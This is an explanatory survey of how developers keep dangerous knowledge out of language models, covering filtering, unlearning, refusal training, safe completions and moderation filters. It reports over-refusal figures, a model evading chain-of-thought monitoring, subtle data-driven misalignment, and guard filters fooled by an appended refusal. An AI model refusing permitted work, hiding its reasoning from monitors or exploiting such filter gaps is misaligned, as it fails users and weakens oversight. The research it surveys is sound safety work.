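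Text that looks harmless can also have harmful effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act more generally as if it were in the 19th century. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, making it behave against its developer's intentions.

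Filtering also raises a political objection, because filters that remove weapon designs can also remove a massacre from a country's history. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that language models are making it easier to filter out whole viewpoints as well as particular facts. Someone who altered a public collection of text could influence every model trained on it without the developers knowing. A company could reduce this risk by publishing what it removes and why. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content gave no precise details of what or how much they had filtered.

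### Removing knowledge afterwards

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which means changing the model's weights to remove particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further on two sets of texts, one on the unwanted subject and one on subjects to keep. This training changes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, pushing them towards a random pattern for the unwanted texts while holding them steady for the others. A related method, circuit breaking, instead pushes the numbers for unwanted texts away from their original pattern.

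Methods such as circuit breaking are much cheaper than pretraining a new model on filtered data and can look just as effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version with hidden options. It also reduced the model's ability to answer from an abstract in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But its effect faded quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to weapons. A business that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own documents might therefore remove the protection by accident.

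The likely reason is that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of erasing it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that many methods mainly make the unwanted answers less probable and leave the underlying knowledge in place. A small amount of text, either in the prompt or in further training, can bring it back. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering with placeholders as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

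Unlearning can also damage useful knowledge without anyone noticing. Developers usually check for damage with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from law to virology, so a model could lose much of its legitimate virology and still get a high overall score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds expert-level questions that are safe but close to the forbidden subject. A developer removing knowledge of toxins could use such questions to check that the model still explains antivenoms correctly.

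Another possible approach is to teach the model false information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their biology documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added these to the later part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

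### Suppressing knowledge or controlling access to it

Developers can also target unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered medical documents out of the training text, which removed 20 percent of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the actual next token less probable. This adds only about 2 percent to the number of training steps.

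The table shows their results for models with about 1 billion weights. The two middle columns give the increase in loss compared with an unfiltered model. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, so a developer wants a large increase for medicine and a small one for biology. The last column gives the amount of medical text from PubMed, a research archive, needed to make each model as good at predicting such text as the unfiltered one.

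| Method | Increase in loss, medical questions | Increase in loss, biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

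Before any fine-tuning, the model treated with RMU appears to have lost the most medical knowledge. Fine-tuning on very little text restores that knowledge, so a developer who tested only the finished model would choose the wrong method. Suppression during pretraining lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering alone and did less damage to biology knowledge than either RMU or token filtering. Its advantage in durability grew with model size, starting at about three times in the smallest model (113 million weights).

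Even so, 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or roughly 15 long novels, and medical papers are easy to download. The figures are far lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text a small model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer questions about dangerous biology. Developers can't tell from either figure how long a filter's effect would last in a model as large as those behind current chatbots.

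Other methods keep the knowledge and restrict access to it. Most chatbots rely on refusal training for this. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes a variation called token inoculation, which trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker appears at the start of its reply, and to refuse otherwise. The company's software inserts the marker for approved users, and a user who types it into a message still gets a refusal. The knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who bypassed the marker would have access to all of it. The method would therefore suit a company that runs its own model much better than one that publishes the weights.

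A method called GRAM stores unwanted knowledge in a separate part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added modules, which are groups of extra adjustable units, to every layer of the network. When the training program reaches a text about virology, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next token, but the program changes only the weights in the virology module. Deleting this module after training removes most of what the model learned from those texts. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, this method worked about as well as filtering such texts out of the training data. It also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as filtering did.

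One training run with four modules produces 16 versions of a model, because the developer can keep or delete each module separately. A vaccine laboratory could then use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. Training 16 separately filtered models would cost far more. But someone still has to decide which texts belong in the virology module. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what they could help a person do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models, and it warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

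## Training the model to refuse or to answer safely

No method yet removes every dangerous fact from a model's weights, so developers also train the model to keep such facts out of its answers. The simplest way is refusal training, which uses written examples of when to decline and when to help. It can work very well on plainly harmful requests, but it can also worsen the model's answers to harmless requests with similar wording.

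### The refusal-training objective

The developer pairs each harmful request with a refusal and each harmless request with a helpful answer. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the paired answers more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the total loss, which is the number the program tries to reduce, as:

L = α Σ<sub>i</sub> l(x<sub>h</sub><sup>i</sup>, y<sub>r</sub><sup>i</sup>; θ) + (1 − α) Σ<sub>j</sub> l(x<sub>b</sub><sup>j</sup>, y<sub>a</sub><sup>j</sup>; θ)

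Here x<sub>h</sub> is a harmful request and y<sub>r</sub> is its refusal, while x<sub>b</sub> is a harmless (benign) request and y<sub>a</sub> is its helpful answer. i and j number the examples, Σ adds up their losses, and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss on one example, l, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the paired response. It is zero if the model is certain to give that response and grows as the probability falls. α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing harmful requests counts relative to helping with harmless ones.

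Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 percent to the refusal of a harmful request and 90 percent to the helpful answer to a harmless one. The two losses are about 4.6 and 0.1. At α = 0.2, the total is 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 1.0. Nearly all of it comes from the harmful request, so training mainly pushes the model to refuse that request. At α = 1, the harmless request drops out of the sum, and the model could start refusing it without raising the loss.

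### How harmless words become refusal triggers

The formula doesn't include the reason a request should be refused. One training request is for the steps to get into a locked filing cabinet at an office and steal the confidential papers inside. The program can lower the loss by linking refusals to breaking in and stealing, but also by linking them to filing cabinets, offices or the words "Explain the steps", which appear in the same request. Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that a model has come to associate with refusing.

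To find these triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. The burglary request became a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. They then tested the rewrites on Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's open 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model that someone had altered to rarely refuse requests.

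Before refusal training, this model refused 3.6 percent of the harmless rewrites. After training at α = 1, it refused all of them. After training at α = 0.2, which put four-fifths of the weight on helpful answers, it still refused 71.4 percent.

The problem also spread beyond the original wording. GPT-4o produced looser versions of each rewrite, such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment", which doesn't mention a cabinet. The model refused 96.4 percent of the loosest versions after training at α = 1 and 45.4 percent at α = 0.2. In a related test on Llama 2, an older model, Xue and colleagues compared the numbers the model computes internally for different requests. By this measure, the ordinary requests it refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ordinary requests it answered were.

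### Matched harmless examples

The obvious remedy is to train on more harmless requests. Developers of open models often use Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples they made from the refusal triggers. The table gives the results for Llama3-Uncensored.

| Test | Before refusal training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
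|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database (SQL) tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused (OR-Bench, hard set) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

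The matched examples led to far better handling of harmless requests, but they also raised compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 1.36 to 7.95 percent. The lower figure is less impressive because it came from a model that also refused almost every school maths problem.

A likely reason for the difference is that generic examples are too easy to tell apart from burglary requests. The model can separate the two sets by topic or style without learning anything about harm. With a request to open a filing cabinet legally, it has to rely mostly on the difference between retrieving documents and stealing them. Similarly, words such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" are routine in database code but sound violent elsewhere, and Xue and colleagues suggest that this sharp contrast makes the two meanings easier to separate.

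The balance between the two errors depends on how closely the examples match the harmful requests, as well as on α. Training on versions of the rewrites that could leave out one detail lowered harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench to 3.46 percent, but raised refusals of general requests from 21.11 to 54.56 percent.

The collapse in maths also depended on the training method. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own graded answers, the model with the generic examples refused none of the maths problems but still refused 98.48 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests. Matched examples reduced this to 57.09 percent but raised harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 8.22 to 25.33 percent. In another variant, each training refusal began with a few words of agreement, so that the model would learn to refuse even after it had started to comply. Matched examples also reduced over-refusal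 in this variant, again with some loss of safety.

Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method counts a useless answer to a maths problem as compliance if it contains no such phrase, and it counts a harmful request as answered if the refusal is worded unusually. The figures are therefore better for comparing training methods than for predicting what users would experience.

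### Leaving out the apology

The wording of the refusals matters, as does the choice of harmless examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, noticed that most safety examples contain a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the refusals between versions of the training set.

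The table shows the share of test requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. Higher is better for the harmless requests, which come from XSTest, and lower is better for the two harmful sets.

| Form of the training refusals | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reasons | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Apology only | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
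| Reasons, then apology | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Reasons only | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reasons only, naming the forbidden act | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Removing the apology from training raised compliance with harmless requests from 0.39 to 0.71. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0.02 on AdvBench and rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct. The model trained with apologies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying the information might cause harm. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to inflate one, and when someone asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous.

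Reasons that named the problematic act, such as "counterfeiting money is illegal," worked better than vague ones such as "this kind of behavior is illegal," which could refer to anything in the request.

Kim and Kim think the fixed opening encourages the model to rely on surface cues. If nearly every refusal starts with the same words, the first token can determine whether the model refuses, and a word like "shoot" in the request may be enough to trigger a refusal. To test this, they blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured how much the model's prediction of its first token changed. They inspected the results for 79 harmless XSTest requests. In the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words reflected what the request was about in 78 cases. In the model trained with apologies and reasons, they did so in only 7 cases, while in 48 they were risky-sounding words and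 in 24 they were uninformative ones.

Compliance with harmless requests was similarly low, at 0.44, even when every explanation in the training set began with the harmless phrase "Thank you for asking!" Repetition is only part of the problem, because varying the apology among 15 phrasings raised compliance to just 0.55.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the apology only to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about taking photographs. Models trained to apologise for other words answered 88 to 90 percent of them. The result for "money" is less clear, because compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when that was the chosen word, but also fell to 42 percent when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot".

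The small rise in harmful compliance deserves some attention because it also appeared in Mistral-7B, where it went from 0.01 to 0.04 on AdvBench and from 0 to 0.06 on MaliciousInstruct. On four tests with disguised harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.20 without the apology and 0.21 with it. Over-refusal also fell in models with up to 72 billion weights and when training sets contained up to 2,048 harmful requests. These experiments give good reason to reconsider the stock apology, but every model in them started from a base version with very little safety training.

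### Reasoning over a written policy

Kim and Kim also tried putting "Let's think step by step" before each test request, but this did little to reduce over-refusal. The phrase gives the model more time to reason but no rule to apply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that provides both time to reason and a rule. It trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

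OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety examples. It gives this model requests along with the relevant part of its written safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer. Another model checks the results against the policy and discards poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the original model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with a grader that can read the policy.

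In older methods, people or models use the policy to label answers as good or bad. The new model is trained only on the labeled answers, so it has to infer the rule from examples, as the filing-cabinet model did. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the text of the rule. The company doesn't need human-written answers or a long policy in every conversation, though the model still has to generate its reasoning each time.

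OpenAI illustrates the method with a coded message in which a user asks how to take payments that the police can't trace. Its o1 model decoded the message, recognised an attempt to evade the police, recalled the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refused. A model that mainly associates refusals with certain words might not refuse, because the coded text doesn't contain those words.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests in XSTest. But o1 differed from the other models in more than its safety training, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from teaching it the policy.

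### Policy reasoning in small open models

Outside researchers have tried similar methods on much smaller open models, with mixed results. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) put detailed safety rules in the prompt, told each model to reason about them, and then sent it harmful requests disguised by an automated attack. Llama-3-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, complied with 44 percent of these requests without the rules and 78 percent with them. For Deepthought-8B, which is trained to reason, compliance fell from 84 percent without the rules to 56 percent with them.

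The rules made all three models that Jin and colleagues tested less helpful with harmless requests. They suggest that a long list of prohibitions makes a model match requests against the list. It may then flag the word "eliminate" in a manager's question about cutting jobs, but miss a harmful request that no rule mentions. A short general rule with a few worked cases made every model safer than the long list did. Case rules similarly helped the commercial message-sorting system that Sun and Zhang studied.

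Jin and colleagues also trained models on 500 examples. The table shows the share of disguised harmful requests that each model answered after this training, under the same attack.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% |
| Plain refusals | 37% | 51% |
| Reasoning over detailed rules | 38% | 80% |
| Reasoning over a short rule and cases | 30% | 79% |

Plain refusals protected Deepthought-8B best, but they made both models refuse many more harmless requests. Reasoning over cases reduced helpfulness less. The researchers then added reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning about such cases, and report that this reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

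Training a small model to reason about safety can still make it very cautious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. The original model refused 1.6 percent of the safe requests in the XSTest benchmark, while the two versions refused 41.2 percent and 36.4 percent. Both versions refused every harmful request stated directly, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. Training a reasoning model on short stock refusals can restore its refusals but substantially weaken its reasoning, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026).

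One difficulty is that small models usually learn by imitating reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied many pairs of teachers and students and found that a bigger teacher didn't always produce a safer student. A weak teacher could also make a student much less capable. One student with 14 billion weights lost 48 to 57 percent of its performance on general tests after imitating a teacher with 1.5 billion.

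The students also kept some unsafe habits from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang asked each one for eight answers to every harmful request. For many requests that a student had failed at first, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers tended to resemble the original model's internal processing more closely, so the researchers selected whichever answer resembled it least. On three test sets, this reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent. But the method requires generating eight answers, and scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by about 8 and 11 percent.

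A model may also write reasoning about safety without using it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, call this a "rubber stamp". They gave 1,000 plainly harmful requests to four open models with up to 20 billion weights and scored both the reasoning and the answers. The reasoning usually stayed safe and seldom explored what a harmful answer would involve. When the reasoning did become harmful, the answer tended to as well. The experiment is only indirect evidence about how the models handle ambiguous requests, since it didn't test any.

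Kim and Kumar's remedy is to reward the model for considering a harmful reading and then returning to a safe answer. An automatic tool scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the final answer separately, from 0 to 1. On harmful requests, the reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its harmfulness score. When they applied the combined reward to the whole text, the reasoning grew increasingly harmful, even on ordinary requests, and the answers became less helpful. They therefore applied each reward only to its own part of the text.

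The resulting model had 1.5 billion weights and performed about as well as an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion, while refusing fewer harmless requests than other models of its size. A company that used this method would have to hide the reasoning from users, since it might contain the harmful material that the answer leaves out.

### Safe completions

Even a model that reasons well about a policy has poor options if the policy allows only full help or refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example involving o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. o3 fully answered a request, phrased as an engineering problem, for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. It based its decisions on the user's apparent intent,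 although the risk came from the figures in the answer.

Their alternative is safe completion, in which the model gives the harmless part of what someone asked for and leaves out the harmful detail. They first use the deliberative-alignment method to teach the model three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational details, or decline and suggest something else. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer as:

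r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for an answer that follows the policy and 0 for a serious violation, with values in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and offering useful alternatives. The example below uses invented scores to apply the formula to the question about a dangerous dose of morphine, under a policy that forbids giving the figure.

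| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Signs of an overdose and whom to call | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same advice with a strong hint about the figure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. If they were added, the answer with the exact figure would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal. Unlike training on stock apologies, the formula also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal.

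OpenAI had to change its policy to match. The old rule on crime required the model to refuse whenever a user seemed to be asking for instructions. The new rule is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. But it should decline if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

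Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The model trained with safe completion gave safer answers to dual-use requests and about equally safe answers to clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale.

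That last gain partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal a score of 1 and an answer that adds safety education a 2, even if the answer does nothing the user asked for. The gains on harmless and dual-use requests were smaller but matter more to ordinary users.

Outside reviewers also preferred the new method. They judged answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30 percent.

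The remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it had trained on safe completions, with o3 on 620 requests related to biological risks. Among the answers that broke the policy, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's and 42.7 percent of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to safe completion.

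A partial answer gives a malicious user more than a flat refusal does. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Safe completion can also give legitimate users less help. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested asking the manufacturer, so a licensed firework technician who had been getting answers from o3 would find it less useful. The hospice nurse would have the same complaint about the morphine policy.

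### What is known about the frontier models of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, publish test results but few details of the examples they train on. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to reason using the company's policies. Its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests is the safe-completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor its actions break the policy. Because a bare refusal can count as a safe completion, the company measures over-refusal separately. Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and added fewer unnecessary or judgmental warnings.

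The training seems to carry over to some unfamiliar attacks. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed attack tests came from a model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra still refused most of them.

However, Astra's chain of thought may be harder to check. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but the finding still weakens the case for reading a model's reasoning to see whether it has applied the policy honestly.

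The balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can change from one model to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model while still responding safely to most harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects but gave poor answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website improved its answers.

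These reports don't establish whether frontier models still have refusal triggers. Outsiders can test a finished model with harmless questions, but Xue and colleagues' method starts from the harmful requests used in training, which companies generally keep private. Kim and Kim had the same problem with the official chat versions of their small models. One, Mistral-7B-Instruct, complied with about 70 percent of harmful requests, and Kim and Kim could not determine why without its training data.

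Anthropic also found another weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. This would help the nurse asking about morphine, but it would also help the nephew who falsely claims to be a nurse.

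## Training a separate filter and choosing where it sits

Refusal training leaves gaps, so companies commonly add a filter to check the user's message, the model's answer or both. They can retrain or replace the filter without changing the chatbot's model. But a filter also learns from examples and can pick up accidental patterns from them. How well it works depends on where the developer puts it.

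### Learning from labelled conversations

Many current filters are small language models that a developer has fine-tuned on pairs of messages and answers, each with a label of harmful or harmless. For each pair, the filter gives a probability p that the answer is harmful, and training reduces this loss:

l = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. As in refusal training, the formula includes the label but not the reason for it, so the filter can lower its loss by relying on any feature that happens to predict the label.

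Collecting training examples is difficult because a filter must be trained on harmful answers, which a well-trained chatbot seldom gives. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, in which developers get the harmless answers from a safety-trained model and the harmful ones from a model without safety training.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, also collected safe and unsafe answers to the same kinds of message. They generated messages from imaginary malicious users, had language models answer them both safely and unsafely, and added more routine conversations from a public dataset. After cutting many of the conversations off partway, they had 62,000 full and partial examples. They labelled these by the kind of reply the model gave and the strength of the evidence of harm, with "uncertain" as a possible verdict. They trained the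 filter, a model with 4 billion weights, on a single specialised chip.

### When a refusal looks like safety

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so a dataset of its answers will contain many refusals labeled "harmless". Feng and colleagues counted these refusals in WildGuardMix, a widely used public dataset. The table covers the dataset's 21,286 answers to harmful prompts.

| | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
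|---|---|---|
| **Refusals** | 10,651 | 0 |
| **Other answers** | 2,294 | 8,341 |

The labels may well be right, since a plain refusal is harmless. But no answer in the dataset contains both a refusal and harmful material, so a filter never has to learn which of the two matters. A second dataset, GR-Train, has 19,750 refusals, only 114 of them labeled "harmful".

Feng and colleagues tested whether filters had learned this shortcut by adding a short refusal to harmful answers from a test set, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted how often this changed a filter's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they added sentences that were not refusals. They tried three sentences of each kind and counted an answer if any of the three changed the verdict.

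| Filter | Source of training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught about 67 percent of the harmful answers. After the researchers added a refusal, it caught only about 30 percent of the full set, including the answers it had originally missed. On another test set, the refusals changed up to 59 percent of its verdicts.

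The shortcut also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose makers have not published the composition of their training data. In the three families that came in two sizes, the smaller filter was usually worse, by an average of 6 to 7.5 percentage points, which is a problem for a company that wants to filter every message at low cost.

Some of these filters also label whether an answer is a refusal, and this label didn't always change when the harm label did. When an added refusal made the larger Qwen3Guard label a harmful answer harmless, the filter reclassified the answer as a refusal less than a fifth of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is partly separate from the ability to recognise refusals, which suggests that a developer could remove the shortcut without losing that ability.

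More varied training data seems to help. Aegis2 includes 5,200 artificial safe answers in which a model refuses directly, offers other help, explains the danger or steers the conversation elsewhere. For the two filters trained on Aegis2 data, a refusal changed only slightly more verdicts than a control sentence did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the filters also differ in their underlying models and no filter was compared with and without the extra answers.

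Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven finished filters. They searched each network for the small parts most responsible for the shortcut and switched off between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the candidates. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.39 to 3.44 percent, while the filters' F1 scores on unaltered answers hardly changed. The share fell by more than 90 percent for five of the filters but only by about half for the two GuardReasoner models. The method needs examples of the shortcut, so a developer has to discover an accidental pattern before removing it this way.

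### Message, answer or both

A filter on the user's message can stop a harmful request before the chatbot uses any computing power on it, but it has to judge the request without knowing how the chatbot would respond. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) argues that this causes much of the over-refusal it found in filters for chatbots that accept images. These filters block a risky-looking message even if the model would have declined it politely or answered it safely.

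A filter that reads the chatbot's answer as well as the user's message can wrongly block fewer harmless requests. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, tested one small filter on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate was 26.2 percent when it read only the message and 17.1 percent when it also read the finished answer.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared the placements in more detail. The researchers used 1,250 short English conversations, each with one message and one answer. Trained annotators wrote the messages to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the rest, with no outside filter running. People then rated the severity of every message and answer, and the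 relevance of every answer. The researchers counted the upper two severity levels as harmful.

The researchers then ran Microsoft's commercial filter, Azure AI Content Safety, on the messages, the answers or both. They judged each arrangement by two outcomes:

- **Usefulness** is the share of all conversations in which the user sees an answer that is both harmless and relevant.
- **Harmful exposure** is the share of all conversations in which the user sees a harmful answer.

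| Where the filter acts | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Conversations blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% | 0% |
| Message only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% | 3.28% |
| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% | 2.08% |
| Message and answer | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% | 5.20% |
| Answer, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% | 0% |

Every column is a percentage of all 1,250 conversations. Filtering only the answers kept far more useful conversations than filtering the messages, but it let through 30 harmful answers instead of 16. Using both filters cut the number to 12.

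Of the 622 conversations the message filter blocked, only 41 began with a message that people had rated harmless. Usefulness fell mainly because the filter also blocked the chatbots' replies, and most of their replies to harmful messages were safe and relevant. The usefulness measure gives credit for refusals that explain why and suggest something better. With a message filter, a person who wrote about hurting themselves could get a standard policy notice instead of a reply to what they had said.

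The answer filter was also less accurate than its usefulness score suggests. The figures imply that only 16 of the 120 answers it blocked were harmful, and that it missed 30 other harmful answers. Hu and colleagues note that the filter was designed mainly for short text like a user's message. A filter trained on long answers might do better in that position and change the comparison.

They suggest that each company decide how much harmful exposure it can accept and then choose the most useful filter arrangement below that ceiling. In this test, a ceiling of 2.5 percent would favour filtering only answers. A ceiling of 2 percent would favour filtering only messages, despite the great loss of usefulness, and a ceiling of 1 percent would require filtering both. No arrangement could meet a ceiling of 0.5 percent. A real company would set a far lower ceiling than any of these, because the test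 contains many more harmful messages than ordinary traffic does.

The order was the same in a second test, which used 5,654 messages from the public dataset ToxicChat, new answers from GPT-5 and a different filter. Usefulness was 84.3 percent and harmful exposure 0.28 percent with a message filter, compared with 92.6 and 0.62 percent with an answer filter and 83.2 and 0.19 percent with both. Language models supplied the labels. The filter's makers had trained it on about half of the messages, but the order held when the researchers left those out.

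Both tests used models that already handle most harmful requests safely, so an answer filter had little left to catch. The result may not hold for a model with weaker safety training.

### A worked example from real traffic

Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of use to test what would happen if the company dropped the message filter and kept the answer filter. The last row of each pair below converts the published percentages into approximate counts.

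| | Both filters | Answer filter only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless messages blocked**, share of all turns | 0.1183% | 0.0931% | −0.0252 points |
| Approximate count in the replay | 178 | 140 | −38 |
| **Harmful answers**, share of answers shown | 0.0785% | 0.0798% | +0.0013 points |
| Approximate count in the replay | 118 | 120 | +2 |

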